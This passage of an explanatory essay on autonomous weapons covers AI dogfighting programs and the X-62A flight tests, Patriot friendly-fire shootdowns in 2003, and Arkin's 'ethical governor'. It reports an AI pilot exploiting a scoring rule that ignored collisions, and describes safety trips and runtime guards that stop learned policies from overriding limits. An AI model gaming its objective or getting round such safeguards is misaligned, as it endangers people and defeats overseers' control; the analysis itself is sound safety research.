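Lockheed's engineers also found that their program could win a fight on one computer and lose the same fight on another. On different types of graphics processor, identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one millionth. Pope and colleagues suspect that the processors round numbers differently, but they did not confirm this. The program sets its controls 50 times a second, so a five-minute fight contains 15,000 decisions. Each decision starts from where the last one left the aircraft, so the tiny differences grow until the jet is in a very different position.

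They dealt with this by cutting off the program's inputs after six decimal places and its outputs after two, and training every policy that way. The rounding differences could turn losses into wins as well as wins into losses, so the program was not necessarily worse on the second processor. A weapons developer can compare average results across two kinds of hardware, but cannot assume that a particular fight will end the same way on both. An investigator who replays a wrongful attack on a different processor may see the weapon behave differently.

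### A flaw or a good tactic?

Heron's program probably learned the goal the contest set, since its head-on attacks scored well under the rules. Any error was therefore in the rules, and whether they were wrong depends on what DARPA wanted from an AI pilot.

One view is that the program found a useful tactic. The 500-foot rule exists for training, and another U.S. Navy manual, *Air Combat Maneuvering*, tells student pilots that in real combat they must also consider what the enemy can do, for instance when it can shoot forwards during a head-on pass. An air force can also take more risks with an aircraft that has no pilot aboard. Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could be sacrificed to draw fire away from people. If flying debris had destroyed Heron's aircraft in a quarter of its 213 victories, its losses would have risen from 16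 to about 69, and its kill ratio would have fallen from 13 to 1 to about 3 to 1. An air force might accept that ratio for a cheap drone.

The Air Combat Evolution programme also planned for crewed jets, in which the AI would handle the dogfight while a human pilot managed the wider battle from the cockpit. Pope and colleagues, whose program had lost to Heron's, suggest that their own program would make a better co-pilot or wingman where survival matters most. When a person is in the jet, a score that ignores collisions leaves out the pilot's survival, which the designers certainly want.

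The tactic also depended on information that no real fighter has. The simulator gave each program its enemy's exact position, with no sensor noise, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. At 500 feet the cone of fire is only about 17 feet across, so an error of 10 feet in the enemy's position could spoil the shot. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA and co-wrote the Lockheed paper, also expressed doubts in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), saying that simulation is "doomed to succeed" and that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact". He noticed "peculiar behaviors" but did not identify an artefact.

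The damage formula is enough to explain the very close passes, since it encourages a program to keep aiming down to 500 feet and has no penalty for what happens after that. Heron's accuracy is harder to judge, because it could be a real advantage over human pilots or could disappear once the program has to rely on radar or a camera. Only flight tests with real sensors could settle that.

### From the simulator to a real F-16

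Fighter pilots were reluctant to trust AI in the air. Javorsek said that they "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone" (Fortune, 2020). General Mark Kelly, who headed the Air Force's combat command, insisted that pilots had to be satisfied that uncrewed wingmen were safe before the service bought thousands of them. This reluctance to field a weapon led to slow, careful testing. The Air Force had time for this, unlike a soldier deciding whether to fire.

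The test aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board who could take over. DARPA had planned to test the software on small drones first, but went straight to the full-size jet. The programs flew against simulated enemies with simulated weapons, and the flights showed "some differences" from the simulator's results, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

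Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme by then, said that the simulator had also contained no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Engineers added them before the live dogfights, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported. Human pilots black out under heavy g-forces and know that wings can break, but a program learns about structural limits only if someone includes them in its training.

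In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The team progressed from defensive manoeuvres to attacks and then to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is 20 times the distance of Heron's closest passes. According to an Air Force announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Hefron declined to say who won because the results are secret, and he told Breaking Defense (2024) that the question missed much of what the team had tested. The flights are good evidence that the AI could fly safely under supervision, but little evidence of whether Heron's tactic would work in a real fight.

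Much of that safety came from an older system. The X-62A monitors more than 200 limits. When it approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that his team had left this system alone when they gave the jet to "these completely unproven robots". This works like the approval lock that could have stopped Hamilton's drone, because the learned policy cannot override a limit to gain points. It also speeds up research. The team can change an AI program after a flight and fly the new version within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The published accounts of the dogfights don't give the number of automatic trips, so the lack of pilot intervention doesn't prove that the AI stayed well inside the limits.

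Cutting off the AI altogether also ends whatever the aircraft was doing. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a gentler method, which they tested on the same jet. Their software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, such as returning to level flight, and measures how close the predicted path would come to a limit. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, using a weight λ between 0 and 1. Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, λ rises, and at 1 the backup takes over.

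In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the software kept the jet within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human flew these tests, though the method can also supervise an AI. Engineers could probably add a minimum distance from other aircraft as another limit. But the method only works with limits that engineers can calculate from the aircraft's state, so it is far better suited to preventing a collision than to recognising a pilot who is trying to surrender.

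By 2025 the X-62A had still not flown AI with real sensors, against jamming or against an uncooperative opponent, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). DARPA's next programme, AIR, is meant to address some of these gaps by having several AI aircraft fight with incomplete and uncertain information.

In April 2026, during the Air Force's HAVE HEAT tests, an AI program flew the X-62A using live data from an infrared pod that detects an aircraft's heat. Over eight flights it carried out 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier flights had usually fed the AI simulated sensor data, while real data is noisy and often incomplete. The result weakens the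 objection that AI pilots need perfect information, but an intercept means flying to a good position for an attack, which takes much less precision than holding an enemy inside a 2-degree cone during a head-on pass.

A parallel series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested stricter safety rules that stop an AI program from crossing limits its users have set. The next upgrade will give the X-62A a radar, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Air Force is also extending the work to other F-16s through a project called VENOM. The modified jets began flying at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026, and an AI program took control of one in the air about a month later. Pilots still sit in the cockpit and monitor the AI program, according to Stassis's *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026).

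## Patriot missiles that shot down friendly aircraft, 2003

The computer in the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system distinguished aircraft from missiles using hand-written rules, so it could not learn a wrong goal. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three men aboard. An American pilot also fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his F-16.

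A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on the author's more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, the Patriots in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no orders to engage aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

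### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot computer identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria that included their flight profile and the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met these criteria. The designers wanted to stop missiles aimed at the radar, but they had specified roughly anything that descended like a missile and did not reply to the signal. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq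 was known to have.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have shown the battery that the Tornado was friendly. In this system, a ground station sends a radio signal and the aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested it before take-off and found no fault. The air force had a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew didn't know they needed it. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so its crew knew little about what else was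 in the sky.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and they did, killing Kevin Main and David Williams aboard the Tornado. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

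Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes this as the simultaneous failure of three independent systems: the computer's classification, the IFF and the human in the loop. They were not really independent, because the missing IFF reply was one of the reasons the computer classified the Tornado as a missile, and it was also what the crew found when they made their own check. An operator adds very little by confirming a machine's classification with evidence the machine has already used.

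### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy missile site and destroyed the radar with a missile, injuring nobody. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that pilots already feared flying in areas covered by Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Like the Patriot crew, the F-16 pilot had a warning that fitted an enemy weapon and little time to find another explanation.

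After the loss of the Tornado, commanders were reluctant to accept the computer's decisions without checking them, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, ready for ballistic missiles, but it couldn't fire until someone switched a launcher back to "ready".

On 2 April, a Patriot computer reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. Hawley believes that it searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing and locked on to a nearby U.S. Navy F/A-18. Scharre notes that Army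 investigators never established why it hit the jet. Fox News reported at the time that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was on a bombing run near Karbala.

The standby rule resembled the approval lock that would have stopped Hamilton's fictional drone, except that it didn't require a person to approve a particular target. Returning a launcher to ready in effect approved firing at whatever the computer was already tracking. The director thought he was only giving himself the option to fire, but he had no further decision to make.

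An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, also declined to blame the soldiers, according to a Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

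A rare error mattered so much because coalition flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 individual flights. The Board put the ratio at 4,000 to 1.

A computer that recognised every real missile but misread one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile would raise 41 false alarms and 9 true ones over the campaign, so 82 per cent of its alarms would be false. Firing at an alarm would make sense only if letting a missile through were more than 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the computer was "99.9 per cent accurate" would probably fire every time.

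Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But U.S. batteries fired on only eleven targets in the campaign, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against their own side. (Ding arrives at 25 per cent, or three in twelve, by including the F-16 incident.) To bring the share down to 1 per cent with the same traffic, Patriots could have shot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriots had engaged them all, the same two errors would have made up 0.2 per cent of engagements. The Board observed that the Patriots' largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which did not occur.

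Sorties are a crude measure of exposure. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and several could see the same aircraft, so the Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. The F/A-18 also doesn't fit the calculation neatly, because the computer had reported a missile where there was nothing. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, so the Tornado was the only target in the campaign that U.S. Patriots engaged as an anti-radiation missile.

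### Why testing did not prevent it

The false missile of 2 April came from a problem that a test of a single battery could not reveal. Ding explains that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", false missile trajectories. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, sketches a possible mechanism. A radar works out an object's distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If it picks up the echo of a neighbour's pulse instead, its estimate is wrong by

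(*c* Δ*t* + Δ*R*)/2,

where *c* is the speed of light, Δ*t* is the difference in the two radars' timing and Δ*R* is the difference in the distances the pulses travel. A timing difference of 100 microseconds puts the ghost 15 kilometres nearer or farther than the real aircraft. If that difference grows by 7 microseconds every second, the ghost moves at about one kilometre per second, roughly the speed of a short-range ballistic missile.

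Even so, the soldiers had seen these ghosts before. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), citing the Texas television reporter Robert Riggs, says they appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. Crews tried to check them with other batteries by mobile phone, but the phones often didn't work.

The broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles were harder to fault on a test range. They do well in tests of whether the system catches such missiles, because they miss fewer of them, and the drawback appears only when friendly aircraft fly similar paths with their IFF silent. Yet operational tests had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army neither fixed the problem nor taught operators about it, Ding reports. Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it "remains puzzled" that nobody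 had found the resolve to fix it.

Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. The Army and its contractor, Raytheon, settled the requirements, then designed, built and tested the system in sequence, so soldiers tried it only when changing its basic design had become too expensive. He sees the same pattern in the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A clock error in the Patriot grew the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

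A Raytheon engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been hostile, whereas Patriot worked in lower, crowded skies. Engineers moved rules that were reasonable in one setting to another where their assumptions no longer held, which is distribution shift without any training data. Under early guidance, crews were not to use automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after using it against Scuds in 1991. Hawley described the dangers in a 1992 paper. An investigator who read it after the 2003 incidents told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

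### One flaw in every copy

Scharre uses the Patriot incidents in a wider argument about operational risk. He separates the probability that a weapon fails from the damage it can do before anyone corrects it. That damage depends on the weapon's warhead, how many shots it carries, how far it can roam and how long a person takes to intervene. If a homing missile mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the pilot can stop firing missiles of that type. An unsupervised radar-hunting drone with the same faulty seeker could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

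Every drone of that type would have the same flaw. Scharre accepts that people make mistakes too, but argues that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

His point is about how errors cluster, which an average error rate can hide. Suppose 60 batteries each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking friendly aircraft on a given day. On average, 0.6 batteries will do so each day. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more batteries fail on the same day is about one in two billion. If the errors all come from a single software flaw that some condition triggers everywhere at once, all 60 batteries fail together on one day in a hundred. The average is still 0.6, but a day with 60 failures could cripple an air force.

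Scharre thinks human operators kept the Patriot from making more of these errors. The F/A-18 shootdown was a freak event, but he considers it entirely possible that a fully autonomous Patriot would have encountered the Tornado's circumstances again and fired again. The ghost tracks give his view some support, since hundreds appeared and only one is known to have led to a launch. But some of them may never have met the computer's conditions for firing, so it is hard to say how many aircraft the operators saved. They did not save the Tornado, because a crew approved the launch that destroyed it.

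People also shoot down friendly aircraft without help from automation. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to Task & Purpose, the ship also fired on a second jet, and the investigation found that the admiral in charge should have stepped in to stop it. On the night of 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S. Jets* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired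 all three missiles, which Central Command would not confirm. The best-known mistaken shootdown, though, that of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988, involved a crew reading a highly automated system's displays.

These cases show that having a person in the loop does not prevent wrongful attacks, and Scharre never claimed it did. They also show that people repeat errors, because someone who has mistaken one jet for an enemy is likely to mistake the next. But these errors were confined to one ship and, if the report is right, one cockpit, whereas a software flaw can cause the same error in every weapon that runs the software.

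The weak point in Scharre's argument is his assumption that people differ. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened. If every crew has practised the same drill and learned to trust the same symbol, 60 crews may behave much like 60 copies of one program.

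### Training crews to doubt the machine

Hawley argues that automation changes the operator's job without making it easier. Operators who once controlled each engagement now mostly watch, and they lose practice at the skills they need when something goes wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods, and experiments on automation bias have found related weaknesses.

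The Army had made matters worse before the war by reducing the training and experience of Patriot crews. Its own board criticised the training as "rote drills", in which crews succeeded by completing the steps in order. Such drills teach operators how to launch at an anti-radiation missile, but give them no practice at noticing that the supposed missile is flying like an aircraft returning to base. Hawley wants crews to accept that the system makes mistakes, learn from experience where they can trust it, and practise on hard and ambiguous cases. He doubts that training can solve the whole problem, because even a skilled person may not be able to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

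The Defense Science Board was more hopeful and called for greater operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Ding disagrees with the emphasis on operators because even experienced crews would have had little time or information with which to overrule the Patriot's classification. The Tornado case suggests a middle position. The crew couldn't have identified the aircraft, but they could have held fire for a while, and the computer would probably have corrected itself. Waiting takes less skill than identification, but it is dangerous if the missile is real, so a crew would need to know how rarely such alarms were true before taking that risk.

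After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The order reflected a reluctance to trust a weapon already in the field. The Patriots launched nothing more in that campaign, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested in that situation. The Air Force still held this authority over Patriot firing when he wrote in 2017.

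Britain's recommendations included an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and closer co-ordination over airspace between the organisations that planned flights and those that ran operations. The Defense Science Board proposed fixing Mode 4 and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army increased oversight of the Patriot's firing process, taught crews to question the computer's classifications, and trained them on situations like those of 2003.

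Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shoot-downs. Hawley, who had helped the Army investigate them, disagreed in 2017. He said that training had not become substantially longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became expert. He also said that crews testing upgraded Patriot software still made the same kinds of errors as in 2003, especially when a test departed from its script and they faced a situation they had not trained for.

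## The ethical governor: writing the laws of war as rules for a machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out to write rules for when a machine may lawfully kill, a harder task than writing the Patriot's rules for what a missile looks like to a radar. According to the magazine Communications of the ACM, he proposed the project to the U.S. Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year, $300,000 grant. He published a design in 2007, and by 2009 his team had a prototype running in simulation. The team published its rules, so anyone can compare them with the laws they are supposed to express.

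### From decision to trigger

Arkin called the central component an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that decides to attack and the hardware that releases the weapon. A similar lock would have stopped Hamilton's fictional drone just by checking for an operator's approval code, but the governor has to evaluate the attack itself.

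Its rules are statements that a program can find true or false. Prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire. Obligations come from the mission, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If *F*₁ to *F*ₘ are the prohibitions and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the obligations, the governor permits an attack only when

(not *F*₁ and … and not *F*ₘ) and (*O*₁ or … or *O*ₙ)

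is true. One broken prohibition therefore stops the attack, and so does the absence of any obligation. This makes the governor stricter than the law, which allows many attacks that nobody has ordered. The design requires two-key permission to change the prohibitions that come from the law of war, while mission rules can change with each operation. Operators can also override rules, and Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a companion program, a "responsibility advisor", and discuss the consequences of such overrides.

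The robot's sensors must also identify the target with a certainty above a threshold that people set before the mission. The robot can't fire below that threshold, but it can move to get a better view.

If an attack is permitted, the program then looks for a less harmful way to carry it out. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards points that break a prohibition, estimates the "carnage" from each of the others, and keeps the point with the lowest estimate. The target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5, determines how much collateral damage is allowed. The limit is none at 1, low at 2, medium at 3 or 4, and high at 5. If the best release point exceeds the limit, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon meets these conditions, it does not fire.

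### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

In one simulated test, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs finds an enemy convoy inside its permitted zone. A hospital stands to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack, and the order to engage convoys requires it. The military necessity is rated 2, so the drone may cause only low civilian harm. The program selects a bomb and rejects release points where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartments until it finds one that avoids both. The governor permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

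The published procedure finds the least harmful release point for the strongest acceptable weapon, which may not be the least harmful attack. In the team's invented figures, a bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and can kill civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20 per cent chance and can kill civilians within 20 feet. If the missiles' chances are independent, four of them would have a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of destroying the convoy and would probably spare the taxi. But the procedure stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable, so it never compares the missiles with the bomb.

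Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm when choosing their weapons. A lawyer could reasonably object that the program had not done so. A programmer could quickly make it compare every weapon, but would then have to decide how much risk of losing the convoy to accept in order to spare the people in the taxi.

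In another test, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The law behind this rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but the coded version forbids attacking any target near it. An enemy who learned this could protect his tanks by parking them in a cemetery. The rule also doesn't cover funerals, so mourners in an open field would get no protection from it.

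### Better than soldiers?

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), expected robots to behave better than people, though not perfectly. His first reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure reach under a coat may shoot because he could die if he waits. A robot can wait, and if the figure pulls out a grenade, the army loses a machine. Arkin also expected robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to be free of anger and the tendency to fit new evidence to existing beliefs. He thought soldiers might behave better if a robot beside them could report abuses.

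For the human side of the comparison, he relied on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's Office. About 10 per cent said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant or damaged Iraqi property when it was not necessary. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

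The link with anger supports Arkin's argument, though it is only a correlation. The survey's measure of mistreatment does not cover killing, and about 90 per cent of those surveyed did not report mistreating anyone, despite serving in the same war. The survey shows that soldiers could behave better, but it has no figures for robots, so it does not show that machines would do better than soldiers. The Army responded by adding more battlefield ethics to its training, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. Arkin also lists soldiers' reluctance to fire among human failings, although that reluctance can save lives.

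*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) points out that an army can remove fear for one's own life without removing the person. Someone who flies a drone from a distant base is in no danger and can also wait. This is a strong answer to Arkin's first reason, at least while the radio link works. Arkin replies that abuses have also occurred with remotely piloted drones, and he worries that distance makes killing easier.

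### What the rules need to know

In the governor's tests, the simulator supplied the facts, such as "target is in proximity to a cultural landmark". In a war, something has to establish those facts, and three cases show how hard that is.

A good camera can find the rifle carried by a farmer walking along the edge of his field. But a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and Asaro summarises Red Cross guidance that sets three conditions for this. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side of the conflict against the other. A farmer shooting at a patrol meets the last condition and one shooting at thieves does not, but the two may look identical until someone can see what they are shooting at. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) makes the same objection, arguing that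 telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding intentions, which a robot could not do. Soldiers can't see intentions either, but they infer them from what they know about farmers, thieves and the local area. A programmer would have to get that knowledge into the machine.

Suppose two enemy fighters are running for cover. One is hit and falls, and the other puts down his rifle and kneels to bandage him. The governor's procedure is to treat a target who has surrendered or is wounded as a non-combatant and tell friendly forces to take him prisoner. The man on the ground qualifies if he is too badly hurt to fight, although he may be pretending. The kneeling man is neither wounded nor surrendering, and an ordinary rifleman does not become a protected medic by giving first aid. The law therefore still allows an attack on him, though many soldiers would hold their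 fire. A missile aimed at him would also hit the wounded man, whom nobody may target, and lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must weigh harm to wounded enemies as if they were civilians. A rule that treated every dropped rifle as a surrender would protect the kneeling man, but it would also protect a fighter who had put down his rifle to pick up a rocket launcher.

The governor relies on somebody to choose a number in advance for the military necessity of destroying the convoy, but that value depends on what the convoy carries, where it is going and what the commander plans to do tomorrow. If an officer enters 1 instead of 2, the program must reject the bomb that endangers the taxi. If he enters 5, the table allows even "high" collateral damage, a category with no upper limit, so the program could never reject an attack as disproportionate. The team called the table's values purely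 hypothetical, but any working version would need a similar table.

Better sensors would solve some of these problems, but not those where the law itself gives no definite answer.

| Duty | What better sensing could supply | What lawyers have not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether a man is carrying a rifle or a rake, and whether he has fired it | How much doubt is enough to protect him |
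| Hors de combat | Raised hands, a serious wound, a dropped weapon | How to weigh harm to a wounded enemy beside a lawful target |
| Proportionality | How many people are in a building, and how far a blast will reach | How many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify |

Under Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the treaty doesn't specify whether 5 per cent doubt is enough. The governor needs an exact threshold, so its designers or operators would have to choose one. People who make these decisions also apply thresholds, usually without stating them, and Arkin's approach would at least let a court see the number.

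### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's reply

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, and Asaro, a philosopher of technology, helped to found a group in 2009 that called for talks on prohibiting autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2012) argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that robots lack the sensors to tell civilians from fighters, a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program, and the common sense to apply one. The 1977 protocol defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer little guidance.

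Progress in AI has weakened parts of this argument. Sharkey thought limited visual discrimination in narrow settings might arrive within fifty years, but drones that pick out targets by camera are already in use. A language model can apply a vague legal text to a description of a scene without a programmer first defining the text's terms in code. But an officer can't check a language model's judgement line by line, as he could check Arkin's rules, and the model's answer can only be as good as the description it receives.

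Sharkey also distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, which the U.S. military already did with software called "bugsplat". In his example, better software might mean that a strike near a school kills fifty children instead of two hundred. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all. Arkin's search for release points addresses the easy problem, but his table of acceptable damage only records somebody's answer to the hard one.

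Sharkey's main technical complaint is that the governor depends entirely on information from systems that other people have yet to build. He is right, and Arkin's team stated that accurate target recognition was a major assumption. Sharkey goes too far when he writes that the system has no inference engine, since the prototype included a small logic interpreter. But that interpreter could only combine facts it received, and could not work out, for example, that a man with a rifle was guarding his goats.

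Sharkey also objects to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin's wider design includes "guilt", a number that rises each time someone reports a violation. When it passes a maximum, the robot can no longer use lethal force. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests calling it a "weapons disabler", because words like "guilt" and "humane" could lead politicians to believe that a machine has a conscience. A counter that disarms a weapon after repeated errors is still a sensible safeguard against the runaway failures Scharre feared, provided people notice and report the errors.

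Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, concedes much of this. He calls his research "baby-steps", says that it offers nothing ready for the field, and lists target discrimination and recognising people who are hors de combat among the "profound" unsolved problems. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. But he sees no fundamental scientific barrier to robots that, in narrow situations in wars between states, follow the law better than soldiers do, though "not soon and not easily". A permanent ban is premature, in his view, because no one yet knows whether such robots could save civilians.

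This narrowing makes Arkin's claim more plausible, because a robot hunting tanks in an empty desert would rarely encounter civilians. It also excludes counterinsurgency, the kind of war in which the Army surveyed its soldiers.

### Should a better machine decide?

Asaro would object even if the sensors worked. He argues that the law of war requires a person to deliberate about the lives at stake, not just to sort people into targets and non-targets. On his view, no level of accuracy would entitle a machine to decide alone. If a machine could tell civilians from fighters better than soldiers can, he would use it to advise them.

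Suppose a soldier wrongly attacks one time in 100 and a machine one time in 1,000. Arkin would say that using the machine alone saves nine of every ten victims, which could create a moral duty to use it. Under Asaro's arrangement, both have to agree, and if their errors are independent, the rate of wrongful attacks falls to one in 100,000. But if the soldier accepts whatever the machine recommends, as the Patriot crew accepted the symbol for a missile, the rate stays at one in 1,000. Requiring both to agree would also mean missing more lawful targets. Asaro recognises that a badly trained person approving a stream of targets may be "no better than an automaton", so he requires time, training, information and accountability. Arkin doubts that there will be time, because battles are becoming too fast for people to decide well.

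If Arkin is right about the numbers, the disagreement comes down to whether a victim is owed a human decision or only the lowest chance of a wrongful death. Asaro's position would then lead to more wrongful deaths, and he does not estimate how many. Arkin says that a human must always bear responsibility, whether a commander, a policymaker or a scientist, but he leaves open who is responsible for the wrongful deaths that still occur. Davey's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (2016) reports that Asaro told a conference on the ethics of AI that commanders feel less responsible for systems as those systems become harder to predict.

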